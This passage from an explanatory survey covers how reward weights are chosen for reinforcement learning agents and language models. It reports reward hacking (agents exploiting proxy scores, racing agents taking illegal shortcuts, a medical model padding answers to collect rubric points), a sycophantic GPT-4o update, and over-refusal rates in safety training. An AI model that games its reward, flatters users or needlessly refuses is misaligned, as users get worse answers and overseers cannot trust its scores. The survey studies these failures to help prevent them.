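over all combinations of state and action. Suppose the base policy spends 10% of its time on grass and 0.1% in lava. Raising the share for grass to 20% adds 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1 to the divergence. Raising the share for lava to 10% adds about 9.8, because the base policy says so little about what happens there. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this kind of penalty improved the true reward in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of a language model with a learned reward.

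Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, return to worst-case planning. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the proxy is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy, the worst case for a new policy is

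r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

where p is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² is its divergence from the base policy. A positive result guarantees an improvement over the base policy, provided the true reward really has correlation r with the proxy. Two made-up policies show the effect:

| Policy | Proxy reward p | Divergence χ² | Worst case if r = 0.8 | Worst case if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
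| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Bold | 2 | 13 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the cautious policy is guaranteed to improve on the base policy. The bold policy earns twice as much proxy reward but could be worse than the base. With a correlation of 0.6, either policy could be worse than the base.

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same four kinds of task and in a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes. Their method had better worst-case results than the earlier method and was competitive on the true reward. Part of the gain came from measuring more accurately how far the agent had moved from the base policy. When they added this more accurate measure to the earlier method, the agent it trained spent much less time in situations the base policy never reached.

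A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and looks for the worst weights. This restriction makes the agent less cautious, and the worst weights show the designer which feature the agent could most easily exploit. This version performed best when the list of features was right. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation included features missing from training, such as the political cost of pandemic measures, while the more general method performed almost as well as before.

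This approach avoids some of the objections to inverse reward design. It works with ordinary reinforcement learning and neural networks, so it doesn't require solving a planning problem for every possible draft, and the general version doesn't require a weighted sum. It also makes no assumption about how designers make mistakes. But someone has to supply a base policy and a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but they say there is no principled way to choose it. As the table shows, a modest error in r can void the guarantee.

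The result is also a policy, not an estimate of the true weights. The worst-case weights are the ones under which the agent scores badly, so a designer shouldn't copy them into the reward function, but can use them to decide which number to check next. A situation that the base policy never encounters can have an arbitrarily bad reward in the worst case, so the agent has as much reason to avoid the pot of gold as the robot in Lavaland does.

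## Searching for numbers by training agents and scoring the result

A program can take over the trial and error of tuning rewards if it has some way to judge the result. The usual setup has two levels. An outer loop proposes a set of weights w, and an inner loop trains an agent on the reward function with those weights, which produces a policy π(w). A separate score F then judges the policy, and the outer loop uses this score to choose the next weights. The goal is to find

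the w that gives the highest F(π(w))

In Door-Key, F could be the share of 100 test runs in which the trained agent reaches the goal. An agent that loops with the key may earn a return of 20, but its F is 0 because it never reaches the goal.

This is Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward design problem, with F as the fitness function. Their experiment with the hungry and thirsty animal was a search of this kind. A search can find a number like the thirst penalty by measuring its effect on learning. Demonstrations and comparisons can't easily reveal such a number, because nobody values it for its own sake.

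### Choosing which weights to try next

Trying every combination soon takes too many training runs. If the goal reward is fixed at 1 and each of the other four holes has nine possible values, Door-Key would need 9⁴ = 6,561 runs, and one more hole would raise this to 59,049.

Evolutionary search starts with a random population of weight vectors, trains an agent on each and keeps those with the best scores. It creates the next generation by combining weights from two survivors or by changing a survivor's weights slightly, for example by multiplying each by a random factor. Each candidate requires a training run, so five generations of 16 candidates require 80 runs, although those within a generation can run at the same time. Selection depends only on which candidates scored best, so the method still works when behaviour changes abruptly, as it does between drop penalties of 0.47 and 0.48.

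*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) treats reward weights like any other setting of a learning algorithm and searches for good values by training populations of agents and scoring the results. On four simulated robot tasks, with two learning algorithms, the search improved on the baselines, most of all in the more complex tasks.

Bayesian optimisation tries to need fewer runs by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far. For any untried weights, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of its uncertainty. A common rule is to try the weights with the highest value of

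predicted score + κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how much the search explores. Suppose κ is 2, and the model predicts a success rate of 70% ± 2 for a key reward of 0.2 and 60% ± 10 for a key reward of 0.6. The totals are 74 and 80, so the next run uses 0.6. With a handful of weights, a few dozen runs may be enough, but most of them have to happen one after another. The usual models also assume that similar weights lead to similar scores, which is false near a threshold like that of the key loop.

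A third approach calculates how a small change in a weight would alter the agent's next update, and how that would alter the score:

effect on the score = effect of the weight on the policy × effect of the policy on the score

Suppose raising the key reward by 1 would make the next update raise one of the policy's parameters by an extra 0.02, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of this parameter. The product, 0.06, is positive, which is a reason to raise the key reward. The algorithm adds up these products over all the parameters and uses the sum to adjust the weights while the agent learns. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* to weight shaping rewards of unknown quality. Their algorithms learned to ignore some harmful shaping rewards and to make others useful.

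This takes about one training run, with extra computation at each update. But the calculation usually covers only the next update or few updates, and in Door-Key it provides no useful signal until the agent reaches the goal at least occasionally. The weights also change throughout training, so the final values might not work for a new agent.

### Rewards chosen to speed up learning

*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze et al., 2021) presents an algorithm that aims for fast learning directly, without training an agent on every candidate. The designer already knows which policies are acceptable, and the algorithm looks for rewards that quickly distinguish the right action from the alternatives. Suppose the Door-Key agent is three steps from the key and 20 from the goal. If only the goal earns a reward, every action leads to a return of 0 over the next four steps.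 With a reward of 0.2 for the key and a discount rate of 0.99, the right action leads to a return of 0.2 × 0.99² ≈ 0.196, while a step in the wrong direction delays the key until the fifth step and leads to 0.

The algorithm is designed to make such gaps large for many states and short horizons, while keeping an acceptable policy optimal. It also limits how many states carry a reward, so people can understand the reward function. A follow-up, *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), measures how much a reward would improve the agent's current policy, so the best numbers can change during training. For example, an untrained agent might benefit most from a reward for the key, but once it always fetches the key, it might benefit more from a reward for the door.

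Both papers report good results on two navigation tasks. The approach suits a teacher who knows the solution and wants an agent to learn it quickly. A designer who doesn't yet have a good policy still needs trial and error.

### Language models in the outer loop

In Eureka, a language model runs the outer loop. It writes 16 reward functions, then receives the training results of the best one and writes 16 more. Each new version can change the terms and the numbers together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

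*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to a reward function's structure from changes to its numbers. The system stores every reward function in a tree along with its training results. At each step, it picks one to build on, favouring high scores and rarely explored branches. The language model then writes eight new versions. Two have a different structure, two keep the structure but have different numbers, and four use ideas from other reward functions in the tree.

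In one task, two robot hands pass an object between them. When Gao and colleagues prompted the model to change only the numbers, it raised the success bonus from 1 to 2, halved the penalty for holding the hands at unequal distances from the object, and halved the distance from the target at which the agent earns the bonus. The prompt therefore covers numbers inside conditions as well as weights.

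Gao and colleagues trained agents on 80 reward functions for each of seven simulated robot tasks, which took about nine hours per task on four graphics cards. For ten harder two-handed tasks, they used 512 reward functions and about 40 hours per task. The language model cost about $0.32 for one of the running tasks, so nearly all the expense was in training agents. With the same number of reward functions, their method, RF-Agent, did better than Eureka on average.

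Removing both the structure changes and the number changes lowered scores by 20% in one of the two tasks tested and 13% in the other. The experiment didn't remove either kind of change on its own, so it doesn't show how much the new numbers contributed.

### Setting the numbers in a separate step

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* uses a language model to write the reward terms and Bayesian optimisation to choose their sizes. The reason given, as in ELEMENTAL, is that language models are weak at numerical optimisation.

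*R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons instead. It keeps a population of reward functions made of separate modules. A language model rewrites some modules, and the search swaps others between reward functions. To set the numbers, the language model writes several small programs, called critics, that compare pieces of trajectories. *R\** keeps the pieces on which the critics' votes give a confident label, and fits the numbers to these labels as it would to a person's comparisons. The same labelled pieces can test many sets of numbers, so the search doesn't need a training run for each set.

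Voting helps if the critics make different mistakes. Suppose five critics are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the algorithm keeps only the pairs on which at least four agree, it keeps 56% of the pairs, and about 94% of those labels are right. But the same language model writes all the critics, so they may share the same errors about the task, and then their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. Li and colleagues report that their rewards outperformed human-designed ones on a range of robot tasks.

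*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024), by Zeng, Mu and Shao, adjusts the numbers during training. The language model ranks the agent's attempts, and the algorithm checks whether the reward function ranks them the same way. Where the rankings differ, the algorithm changes the numbers to make the language model's ranking more probable. Suppose a robot earns 1 for touching a cube and 0.5 for lifting it. An attempt that touches the cube twice scores 2, and one that touches it once and lifts it scores 1.5. If the language model ranks the second attempt higher, the reward for lifting has to be greater than the reward for touching.

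Updating the weights in this way consistently improved final performance over leaving them at their initial values. Zeng and colleagues compare the changing weights to a curriculum, in which the emphasis shifts as the learner improves. The improvement may therefore come partly from the sequence of weights, not only from their final values.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets the numbers from the training records. It keeps a pool of reward modules from round to round and gives each module two credit scores. For the first, the language model proposes weights, and the algorithm rescales them to add up to 1. The second is the correlation between the module's reward and the agent's performance during training. It averages the correlation between the reward and performance curves with the correlation between their changes, allowing for a delay between the curves. The algorithm smooths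 both scores over successive rounds, then rescales the correlations by taking exp(correlation ÷ 0.25) for each module and dividing by the total. The module's weight is the average of its two scores.

With made-up scores for a running robot, this gives

| Module | Language model's credit | Correlation | Rescaled correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
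| Staying upright | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Moving smoothly | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

If there are more than five modules, the algorithm selects five for the reward function, giving a selection bonus to those it has rarely tried. If performance falls too far below the best so far, the algorithm returns to the previous pool.

Computing the correlation takes little extra computation because the training run has already happened, but it is an imperfect guide to a module's weight. Multiplying a module's output by ten doesn't change its correlation with performance, although it makes the module ten times as influential. The language model therefore has to write modules with outputs of similar size. Correlation is also a poor guide for rare events. A penalty for an accident that happens once in a thousand runs would barely correlate with performance, however important the penalty is.

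MLREF used 81 training runs per task, about as many as Eureka and RF-Agent. In ten two-handed tasks, its average success rate was 0.708, compared with 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent. For the seven other tasks, Liu and colleagues normalised the scores so that 1 equals the performance of an agent trained on a human-written reward, and MLREF's average was 25.2% higher than the next best method's.

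Nearly all of that lead comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The human-written reward works so badly there that MLREF's success rate of 99.7% becomes a normalised score of nearly 14. Without this task, the averages would be 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent. MLREF had the best result on 6 of the 17 tasks.

A test on three tasks gives more direct evidence about the weights. When the language model set them without the credit scores, performance fell on all three, from 12.5 to 11.7 in running, from 0.99 to 0.83 in opening a bottle and from 0.31 to 0.04 in stacking blocks, though the stacking results varied widely between training runs. The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, so newer models may still need help setting the weights.

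### Freezing everything but the weights

*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language model more tightly. The model first turns an instruction such as "open the drawer" into a program with several stages, each with conditions such as aligning the gripper with the handle. A planning controller, which calculates its actions instead of learning them, tries to carry out the program in a simulation. A separate success test, fixed before the language model writes the program, checks whether the drawer is open far enough. The language model repairs the program until it passes the test, after which the stages and conditions stay fixed.

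During training, the language model can still change the relative weights of the conditions. It can also change how far the learning algorithm may alter the robot's initial behaviour, which comes from imitating the planner. The weights enter a progress score for each stage:

progress = 1 − (w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₘ)

where each cost c is 0 when the robot meets a condition and close to 1 when it is far from doing so. Suppose the gripper is nearly aligned, with a cost of 0.2, but still some distance from the handle, with a cost of 0.6. Progress is 0.6 with equal weights and 0.5 if distance counts three times as much as alignment.

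The robot earns this part of the reward only when it beats its best progress so far in the stage. If it moves from 0.6 to 0.7, back to 0.5 and then to 0.7 again, it earns the reward for the extra 0.1 only once. This means no choice of weights can create a loop like the one with the key, so it is safer to let a language model adjust the weights.

Agents trained this way succeeded in 82% of runs on average across nine tasks, compared with 13% for Eureka, and used about a quarter of the computing time. Part of the saving comes from checking programs with the planner, which doesn't require training an agent. Writing and checking a program took about 0.17 hours of computing time per task.

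Agents that had the program's rewards but no planner to imitate never succeeded at any task. Agents that imitated the planner and then learned from sparse rewards succeeded in 36% of runs. The program's rewards therefore helped a lot once the agent had imitated the planner. None of these comparisons kept the weights fixed, so they don't show how much the language model's adjustments added.

### Reweighting rewards in Gran Turismo

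Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, looked at what happens when a language model has found suitable terms but may have weighted them badly. Their agents raced in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic driving game. The benchmark was GT Sophy, an agent that beats top human players and whose reward function experts had refined over a long time. The researchers gave their own system only a short description of the goal, which was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. One round of the search goes as follows:

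1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum, and chooses the weights.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with comparisons from earlier rounds.
3. An agent trains on each of the five for a fifth of the usual time.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents using video and driving data, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its answers into a ranking.
5. A researcher comments on the best agent, and GPT-4o uses the comments and the training record to improve the reward function.

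After four rounds, new agents train for the full time on the best reward function. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search ten times. Full training takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so the 20 shortened runs in each search would take about 40 days on the same equipment.

In the test races, agents started last against 19 opponents. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten searches produced an agent that stayed within these limits, and three produced one that finished higher than GT Sophy on average. When the system wrote only one reward function per round, eight searches produced an agent within the limits and one produced an agent that finished higher than GT Sophy. When a language model's comments replaced the researcher's, the numbers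 were three and one, so the researcher's comments helped.

GPT-4.1's comparisons agreed with those of people who knew the game in 74% of cases, while the people agreed with each other in 79%. The filter was less successful because it needed about 100 comparisons to predict which reward functions would do well, and each search collected at most 40.

Every generated reward function included terms for collisions, leaving the track and moving forward, so the searches' terms differed less than one might expect. To test this, Ma and colleagues took the best generated reward function, which had outperformed GT Sophy's, and calculated its rewards on a varied set of recorded driving. They then tuned the weights of the other generated functions to match those rewards. After tuning, the functions' rewards had an average correlation of almost 1.0 with the best function's. Nearly all the generated functions,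 even those that had produced poor agents, apparently had terms that could reproduce a good reward function's output.

This suggested that better weights might be enough to fix the bad reward functions. Ma and colleagues tuned the weights of two that had performed poorly and trained new agents with them. Performance improved in one case. In the other, the agents finished higher but had more collisions than expected from the good reward function.

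The rarity of collisions may explain this. Suppose the reward for progress has a standard deviation of 1 from step to step, and a collision happens on one step in 1,000, regardless of progress. A reward function with a collision penalty of 5 then has a correlation of 0.99 with one whose penalty is 1, and also with one that has no collision penalty. The correlation can therefore be close to 1 despite a large error in the penalty that discourages the cars from colliding.

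The tuning also required a good reward function to copy, so a designer can't use it to find the first one. But it shows where a search could save effort. Ma and colleagues had let GPT-4o choose the weights while it wrote the code, and they call better weight tuning an open problem. Copying human experts might not help, because a generated function's similarity to GT Sophy's reward was almost unrelated to how well agents trained with it raced.

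### The outer score

A search can't correct a mistake in F. It looks for the weights with the highest score, so if the score rewards the wrong thing, a better search will find weights that produce it more effectively. The designer still has to specify the score, though not the weights. Ma and colleagues avoided a numerical score during their search partly because designing one can be as hard as designing the reward. For the final test, they had to count time off the course as well as collisions, because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

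A plainer example is the robot task in which two hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. According to Gao and colleagues' list of scores, a run counts as a success if the kettle's spout is within 0.05 of the bucket. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran RF-Agent on the task, it reached a perfect score of 1.000. The agent may well have poured the water, but the score doesn't depend on whether it did.

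Still, writing a score is often easier than writing a reward function. The score only has to identify success, whereas the reward also has to guide an untrained agent towards it. Designing such a reward often takes substantial expertise, according to Liu and colleagues. In Door-Key, checking whether the agent reached the goal is enough to test for success. The search also computes the score only once per candidate, so the test can take a lot of time or resources. It could include watching a video or measuring things the agent can't observe.

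This works well when the unknown numbers only help the agent learn, as in Door-Key, but it is less convincing when they represent a trade-off. If F counts completed car trips, the search will return the collision penalty that leads to the most completed trips. To get an acceptable crash rate, the designer has to either add a crash penalty to F, which requires the number they didn't know, or set a limit on crashes, as Ma and colleagues did. As with limits during training, a limit on very rare events is hard to check because a test may not include any.

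People can also judge the agents directly. For tasks that are hard to score with a formula, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025), in *REvolve*, ask people to compare behaviours and turn the answers into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. This avoids writing F, but someone has to watch the agents in every generation. Comparing every pair takes 10 comparisons for five agents and 120 for 16. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier methods for relying on coarse signals such as success rates, which reveal little about how an agent succeeded.

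Even when F measures the right thing, a set of weights can win the search by luck. Suppose a search tries 80 equally good sets of weights, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest score will be about 24 points above the average. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Eureka's best success rates averaged 18% during the search but 13% in the final evaluation. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and selecting the highest of several noisy results would contribute to it. Agents trained with another learning algorithm can also respond differently to the winning weights, so a designer who changes the algorithm should repeat the search, or at least the final test.

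More search raises the chance of finding good weights, but also of finding weights that score well only by luck or because the score fails to measure something important. *R²E* (2026) uses language models in different roles to explore and refine reward functions, but leaves open how to decide when to stop searching.

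## Setting weights in rewards for language models

Developers also use weighted sums to train language models. Here, the policy chooses each next piece of text, and a trajectory is one complete answer to a prompt. The reward usually comes only at the end of the answer. A program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem by checking the result, but a question from a worried parent has no single correct answer.

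A rubric makes it possible to reward such answers. It is a list of criteria that a good answer should satisfy, often specific to one prompt. People or language models write the criteria, and another language model, the judge, marks each one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general formula for the reward of an answer y to a prompt x as

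r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + wₖsₖ(x, y)

where each s is the judge's score for one criterion, for example 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if it does not. This is the weighted sum from the car journey, with the judge's marks as the features. Researchers often divide it by the sum of the weights, so that a perfect answer gets 1.

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever. The rubric has one criterion about when to go to hospital, with a weight of 1.0, and three minor criteria about fluids, rest and light clothing. Answer A satisfies only the first criterion, and answer B satisfies only the three minor ones.

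| Weight of each minor criterion | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Raising the minor weights from 0.3 to 0.4 reverses the ranking, and the model learns to give household tips instead of the warning. Adding a fourth minor criterion that only B satisfies would have the same effect, even with the weights at 0.3.

Most of the researchers below train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Only differences in reward within the group affect training, so when the reward is a weighted sum, a criterion that every answer satisfies has no effect, however large its weight.

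### Importance categories

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer, and assign each criterion to one of four categories. They chose a weight for each category by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. Only four weights are needed for thousands of rubrics, but all essential criteria count equally, whether they concern a fatal drug interaction or a correct diagnosis.

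In a second version, the judge reads all the criteria with their categories and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The judge decides how much each criterion counts, so nobody has to choose numerical weights.

Gunjal and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts. The single score, for which the judge weighs the criteria itself, worked best overall. On HealthBench, a test whose criteria physicians wrote, training with the single score gave results up to 31% higher than training with a judge that had no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret. A designer who disagrees with a reward from a weighted sum can find the criterion responsible and change its weight, but to change a single score they can only reword the judge's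 instructions, which may not change how it weighs the criteria.

The quality of the criteria also affected performance. In a smaller experiment with the single score, models reached 35.9% on HealthBench when the criteria came from reference answers and 32.0% when the language model wrote them without reference answers.

### Fitting weights to ranked answers

OpenAI had published a more systematic way to find weights a year earlier. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests politely without refusing harmless ones. They already had a reward model, a neural network trained on people's judgements of which answers were more helpful. They added a weighted sum of about 20 features to its score. For most of the features, a language model estimated the probability that a statement about the answer was true, such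 as "the response contains a short apology".

To find the weights, they used a language model to write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the four answers were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. OpenAI's written rules determined the ranking, so nobody had to compare the answers. They then searched for weights that gave each better answer a total reward at least 1 higher than each worse one. They used the same kind of margin loss as in RLAF instead of the Bradley–Terry model.

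Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a judgemental refusal and 1.5 to a perfect one, and the two differ only in the feature for judgemental language. With a weight of −1 on this feature, the totals are 1.0 and 1.5, so the gap and the loss are both 0.5. With a weight of −1.5, the gap is 1 and the loss is zero. The reward model's scores have a fixed scale, so the sizes of the weights matter here as well as their ratios.

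Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response would have been enough. Researchers familiar with the rules compared the chatbot trained with these weights to one trained on human safety ratings. The chatbot with fitted weights gave disallowed content in 2.7% of cases and needlessly refused 3.0% of harmless requests. The chatbot trained on human ratings gave no disallowed content but refused 15.3% of harmless requests.

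Mu and colleagues also tried setting weights by hand: 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for an answer with minor style faults, −1/3 for two kinds of worse answer and −1 for an answer with disallowed content. These weights generally led to more needless refusals than the fitted ones. Multiplying them all by ten made the chatbot about as safe as the one trained on human ratings, with far fewer needless refusals. Fitting therefore gave a better balance, but a designer who cared mainly about safety might have preferred the larger weights. A designer could not make that choice from the comparisons, which only expressed OpenAI's existing rules as numbers.

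Actual outcomes can provide new evidence about what the weights should be. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a method for coding agents in which a language model writes the criteria and proposes weights. Because the proposed weights can overemphasise secondary behaviour, an algorithm then looks for weights that rank past runs in the same order as their actual results. It perturbs the judge's scores during the search so that the weights depend less on judging errors. The method only works for tasks with measurable results, such as whether the code passed its tests.

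### Equal weights with unequal influence

The judge can change a criterion's influence without anyone changing its weight. Instead of a plain yes or no, some methods use the logarithm of the judge's probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no". A judge that is more certain about one criterion gives it more extreme scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the difference between a criterion's average score for answers that satisfy it and its average score for those that don't its reward gain, and show that

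effective weight = assigned weight × reward gain

Suppose three criteria have equal weights. The judge scores the first one +15 or −15 and the other two +5 or −5, so their gains are 30, 10 and 10. An answer that satisfies only the first criterion then beats one that satisfies only the other two.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the correct labels, which a designer would not normally have. With one judge and data set, the share of groups in which every pair of answers was in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that a small gain often means the judge can hardly tell whether an answer satisfies the criterion. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors.

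Their own method instead estimates a typical low and a typical high score for each group of answers and limits scores to that range. If the range is −5 to +5 in the example, the first criterion can no longer outweigh the other two. This method ranked answers better than the alternatives they tested, and they report that using it as the training reward gave the best score on a writing test.

### Difficulty and discrimination

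Exam designers have long dealt with questions that differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply their statistical model to rubrics. In their method, Rubric Response Theory, each answer has an unknown quality z, and the probability that it satisfies a criterion is

P(pass) = Φ(a × (z − b))

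where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The number b is the criterion's difficulty, the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of passing. The number a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability rises with quality. If a is close to 0, good and bad answers pass about equally often, so the verdict reveals little.

The method multiplies the probabilities of all the verdicts on an answer by a prior that makes average quality most likely. The value of z with the highest product becomes the reward. Take two criteria with a discrimination of 1, one of average difficulty (b = 0) and one hard (b = 2), and a standard normal prior:

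| Criteria the answer satisfies | Reward with equal weights | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.52 |
| Only the average one | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Only the hard one | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Both | 1 | 1.39 |

A weighted sum with equal weights can't distinguish the two middle answers, but the model assigns a higher quality to the one that passed the hard criterion. If the second criterion were very easy (b = −2), the answer that failed it would have the lower quality, −0.62 compared with −0.43. A criterion's influence therefore depends on how surprising its verdict is.

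Each prompt has its own rubric, so each criterion is judged on only eight answers, too few to estimate its difficulty reliably. Yazdani and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to predict a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. After each training step, the algorithm estimates the quality of the new answers and adjusts the network to make the verdicts on them more probable. The estimated difficulty of a criterion can therefore fall as the language model improves.

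The researchers compared this with the ordinary weighted sum on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. When they trained Qwen3.5-4B, its answers satisfied an average of 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than with the weighted sum. Its weighted score was also 1.7 points higher, even though the comparison model had trained on that score. On the hard and very hard medical and science criteria, the gains were between 2.8 and 5.6 points. But the average share of criteria satisfied was 0.2 points lower for a second language model and 0.1 points higher for a third. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

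The model of difficulty can also reduce the amount of judging, the slowest part of training in these experiments. For each criterion the judge has not yet marked, the algorithm calculates the Fisher information, which measures how much the verdict should reveal about an answer's quality. With a discrimination of 1 and an estimated quality of 0, the information is 0.64 for a criterion of difficulty 0 but only 0.13 for one of difficulty 2, because the answer would almost certainly fail it. The algorithm picks the criterion with the most information across the group of answers, updates its estimates after the verdicts and then picks the next criterion.

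With half the judging, the method's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum's score with full judging. Judging a random half of the criteria lowered the weighted sum's score by 2.3 points. Halving the judging shortened the method's training steps by about 24% to 29% on the medical and science prompts. But it also removed nearly all of the method's advantage, since the same version had scored 1.2 points above the weighted sum with full judging.

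Rubric Response Theory estimates how informative a criterion is, which may differ greatly from how important it is. In the table, for example, the hard criterion could be a literary reference and the average one a warning to go to hospital. The reward does not use the designer's weights at all. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, so it suits rubrics on which better answers tend to do better on all the criteria. When an answer has to sacrifice brevity for completeness, a single number for quality hides how much each should count, which the weights were supposed to determine. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a later version could estimate several qualities for such rubrics.

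### Weights that follow the model's mistakes

Another option is to give more weight to the criteria the model fails most often. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a criterion's weight is proportional to a constant plus the share of answers that fail it. If the constant is 0.1 and two criteria have pass rates of 90% and 20%, they get 18% and 82% of the total weight. This directs training towards what the model has yet to learn, but a criterion that is unimportant but hard to meet could get most of the weight.

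*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) limits how far such changes can go. It sorts criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindications (things the answer must avoid), and gives each class a higher starting weight than the one below. After each stage of training, it raises the weights of groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average and lowers the others. The classes must stay in order, so a frequently missed nice-to-have can't outweigh a must-have. If each class starts with twice the weight of the one below, no weight can more than double or halve.

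The final weights are not necessarily good for a new model, just as the most useful penalty for the thirsty animal depended on the learner. Fan and Yoon's method changes the wording of the criteria as well as their weights. A new model trained with the final rubric from the start achieved only 5% of the full method's improvement on one test and 21% on another.

### User feedback and sycophancy

A designer can also change the balance between existing terms by adding a new one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

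According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

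Suppose the main signal is 0.3 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, and users' ratings are 0.5 higher for the flattering one. With a weight of 1 on the main signal, the honest answer gets the higher total reward as long as the weight on user ratings is below 0.6. Above that, the flattering answer gets the higher total, even with the same main signal and the same weight on it.

OpenAI gave no figures for its weights, did not report how much the ratings contributed, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings did provide some useful evidence, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A smaller weight might have kept that benefit without letting the ratings override the main signal.

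### What new weights cannot repair

Some faults remain with any reasonable weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case from medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

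| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Single score from a judge that reads all criteria | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When trained on the weighted sum, the model learned to collect easy points. In reply to a parent who wrote that their baby had a fever, the model produced almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. Before training, the researchers had tested how edits to an answer changed its reward. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

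The researchers report only one reweighted version, which did not help. If a designer gave the key advice more weight than all the other criteria combined, every answer that contained it would score higher than every answer that didn't. But the model would still earn extra reward for each additional item, which would encourage long lists that bury the advice.

Grouping removes part of this incentive. If three criteria form a group, an answer that satisfies two of them earns nothing for the group. A failure clause also cancels the group's reward if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The single score did equally well, so strict grouping is not the only remedy. Every trained model in the table was still less appropriate than the untrained one. The groups' rewards still add up, so the model can gain by writing more.

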